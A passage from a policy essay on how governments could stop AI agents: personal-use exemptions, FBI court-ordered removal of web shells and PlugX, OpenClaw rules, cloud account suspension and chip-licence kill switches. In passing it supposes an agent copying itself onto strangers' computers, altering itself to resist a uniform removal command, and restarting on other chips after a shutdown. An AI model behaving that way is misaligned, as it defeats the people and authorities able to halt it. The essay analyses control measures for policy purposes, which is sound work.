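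Legislators have mostly left alone people who run agents on their own computers. The AI Kill Switch Act, as drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives, and the EU's AI Act both exempt purely personal use. The exemption makes sense because incident reports, audits and emergency drills are reasonable requirements for a company with a legal department but would be absurd for one person with a computer.

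But an agent used for personal purposes can still affect strangers. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *Ryneš* (2014). František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, had installed a camera after repeated attacks on his house, and it also recorded the public street. European data protection law exempts purely personal or household activities. The Court held that the exemption did not cover filming a public space, although it accepted that protecting his family could still justify the recording. By the same reasoning, sorting the owner's photographs would count as a household matter for an agent, but logging in to other people's accounts would not.

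A better exemption would free private owners from the paperwork but leave them subject to orders. American drone law does something like this. People who fly drones for fun under the recreational rules don't need a commercial operator's certificate, but the Federal Aviation Administration can still take action against those who endanger aircraft. Korea's emergency power extends to users, which shows that an AI law can cover private owners too. A court order could describe a home agent's conduct and require the owner to switch the agent off and keep its files. An owner who refused would face a fine or imprisonment for contempt.

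### What the FBI has removed from private computers

The FBI has several times deleted malicious software from large numbers of private American computers without first asking the owners. Two of these operations are especially tempting precedents for halting agents.

In early 2021, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into tens of thousands of servers that ran its Exchange email software. They left web shells, small programs that let them come back later, on many of the servers. Most owners removed them after public warnings, but hundreds had not done so by April. On 9 April a federal court in Houston gave the FBI a warrant. The FBI connected to each web shell, copied it as evidence and sent a command that made the server delete it. It did not repair the flaw the hackers had used or look for other malware. Afterwards the FBI tried to notify the owners by email or through their internet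 providers.

The other case concerned PlugX, spying software that a group backed by the Chinese government had planted on Windows computers. French police and Sekoia, a French security company, found that PlugX had a command to delete itself, and that they could send it from an address the hackers had once used. The FBI tested the command to make sure it didn't affect legitimate files. The Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States under nine warrants, the first in August 2024 and the last expiring in January 2025.

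In the Coreflood case, the FBI first asked owners for written consent. A 2016 change to the federal rules of criminal procedure made the later operations easier. One judge can now approve remote searches of computers in five or more judicial districts if hackers have damaged them.

These cases are good precedents for an agent that has copied itself onto strangers' machines. The owners don't know it is there and would want it removed, and a court can approve the removal of every copy at once. Removal would be easier if the copies were identical. The PlugX command worked because all the infected machines responded to the same instruction. Agents that had altered themselves might each need a different method, with a greater risk of damaging something else.

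The comparison with web shells fails when the owner wants the agent. The server owners had no use for the web shells that were removed, but the trading assistant's owner would lose a tool he relies on, perhaps in the middle of a trade. The 2016 rule wouldn't cover him either, since no hacker has damaged his computer. The police would need an ordinary warrant and evidence of a crime. If he never intended the break-in, there may have been no crime, and a civil order would be the better course.

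The web shells and PlugX also gave the FBI a way in, but a well-protected home computer has no such opening. Officials would have to exploit a security flaw in it or require every owner to leave an entrance open, and criminals would look for the same entrance. Visiting the owner in person is simpler, if the owner is known and lives in the country.

### OpenClaw

The best-known agent software for private machines is OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that became popular in early 2026. It runs on its owner's computer and lets a model read files, send messages and use online accounts. Many owners connect it to a hosted model, so the model's developer can still stop those agents by refusing their requests.

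China's industry ministry warned in February that badly configured copies of OpenClaw exposed their owners to attacks and data leaks. It told organisations to check whether their installations were open to the internet and to tighten access, but did not ban the software. In March, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, had been told not to install it on office computers. Meanwhile, a district of Shenzhen was offering subsidies to businesses that built on it. In February, the Dutch data protection authority advised people not to use OpenClaw or similar agents on systems with sensitive data.

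None of these measures required a private owner to end an agent. The Chinese restrictions on office computers have much the same basis as an employer's rules for its own equipment, which hardly anyone would dispute. The warnings let owners decide, which is reasonable when the main risk is to the owner's own data. But warnings do little to protect strangers from a badly configured agent, because the owner may not notice the harm and has less reason to care about it.

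In April, Anthropic stopped letting customers use their flat-rate subscriptions to run OpenClaw, so those who wanted to keep running it with Anthropic's models had to pay for the extra use. This was a commercial decision, not a safety measure, but it constrained agents on private machines more directly and quickly than any of the official warnings could.

### Cutting off computing power

If nobody can find every copy of an agent, an authority might try to deny it the hardware it runs on, usually through a cloud company. The company can suspend one customer's account, which stops all the agents running on it without affecting other customers' agents. If the company checks customers' identities, it can also refuse new accounts to whoever was behind the suspended one.

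Some researchers want to build a shutdown mechanism into the chips. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued for this in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. A chip would stop working unless somebody periodically renewed its operating licence. According to Axios, CNAS says that versions of the technology already exist but need hardening against attempts to get around them, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced ones include it.

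In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie proposes making chip locks harder to defeat by spreading thousands of small, independent security blocks through each chip. Anyone with the right laboratory equipment could target a single lock, but with this design they would have to disable a great many blocks without ruining the chip around them. Each block generates a random number, which the licensing body signs with a secret key, and the block checks the signature before allowing the chip to keep working. Old licences can't be reused because the number is new each time.

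This could make a chip very hard to use without permission, but a licence applies to a chip rather than an agent. In a data centre, one chip may answer requests from hundreds of customers in a minute. Refusing to renew its licence would stop every agent using it, and the harmful one might restart on another chip. To be sure of stopping that agent, the authority would have to let the licences lapse across the whole data centre, or several.

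The length of the licence is also a problem. With a 30-day licence, an agent could run for 15 more days on average after the authority decided to stop it. A one-hour licence would stop agents quickly enough in many emergencies, but every chip would then have to reach the licensing service each hour. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If those hours were consecutive, the outage would halt every hospital, bank and laboratory that used the chips, even though no agent had done anything wrong.

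Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, rejects the idea. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that kill switches or backdoors would create single points of failure and be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing them, since foreign customers may not buy a chip that another government can turn off. But the security concern has some basis, because the licensing body's secret key would be an extremely valuable target for theft.

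Lawful users would bear nearly all of the burden of a chip licence, so it is hard to justify for stopping individual agents. It is easier to justify in an emergency when an AI system has spread through many data centres and nobody can separate its copies from ordinary work. It would then be worth stopping many innocent users for a day, as it was worth grounding every 737 MAX.

Neither a cloud suspension nor a chip licence would stop an agent running on a home computer. The proposals cover the powerful chips in data centres, but a model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. To stop home agents through hardware, governments would have to put locks on ordinary computers and wait years for people to replace the ones they have, whereas the owner's broker can cancel the assistant's access key the same day.
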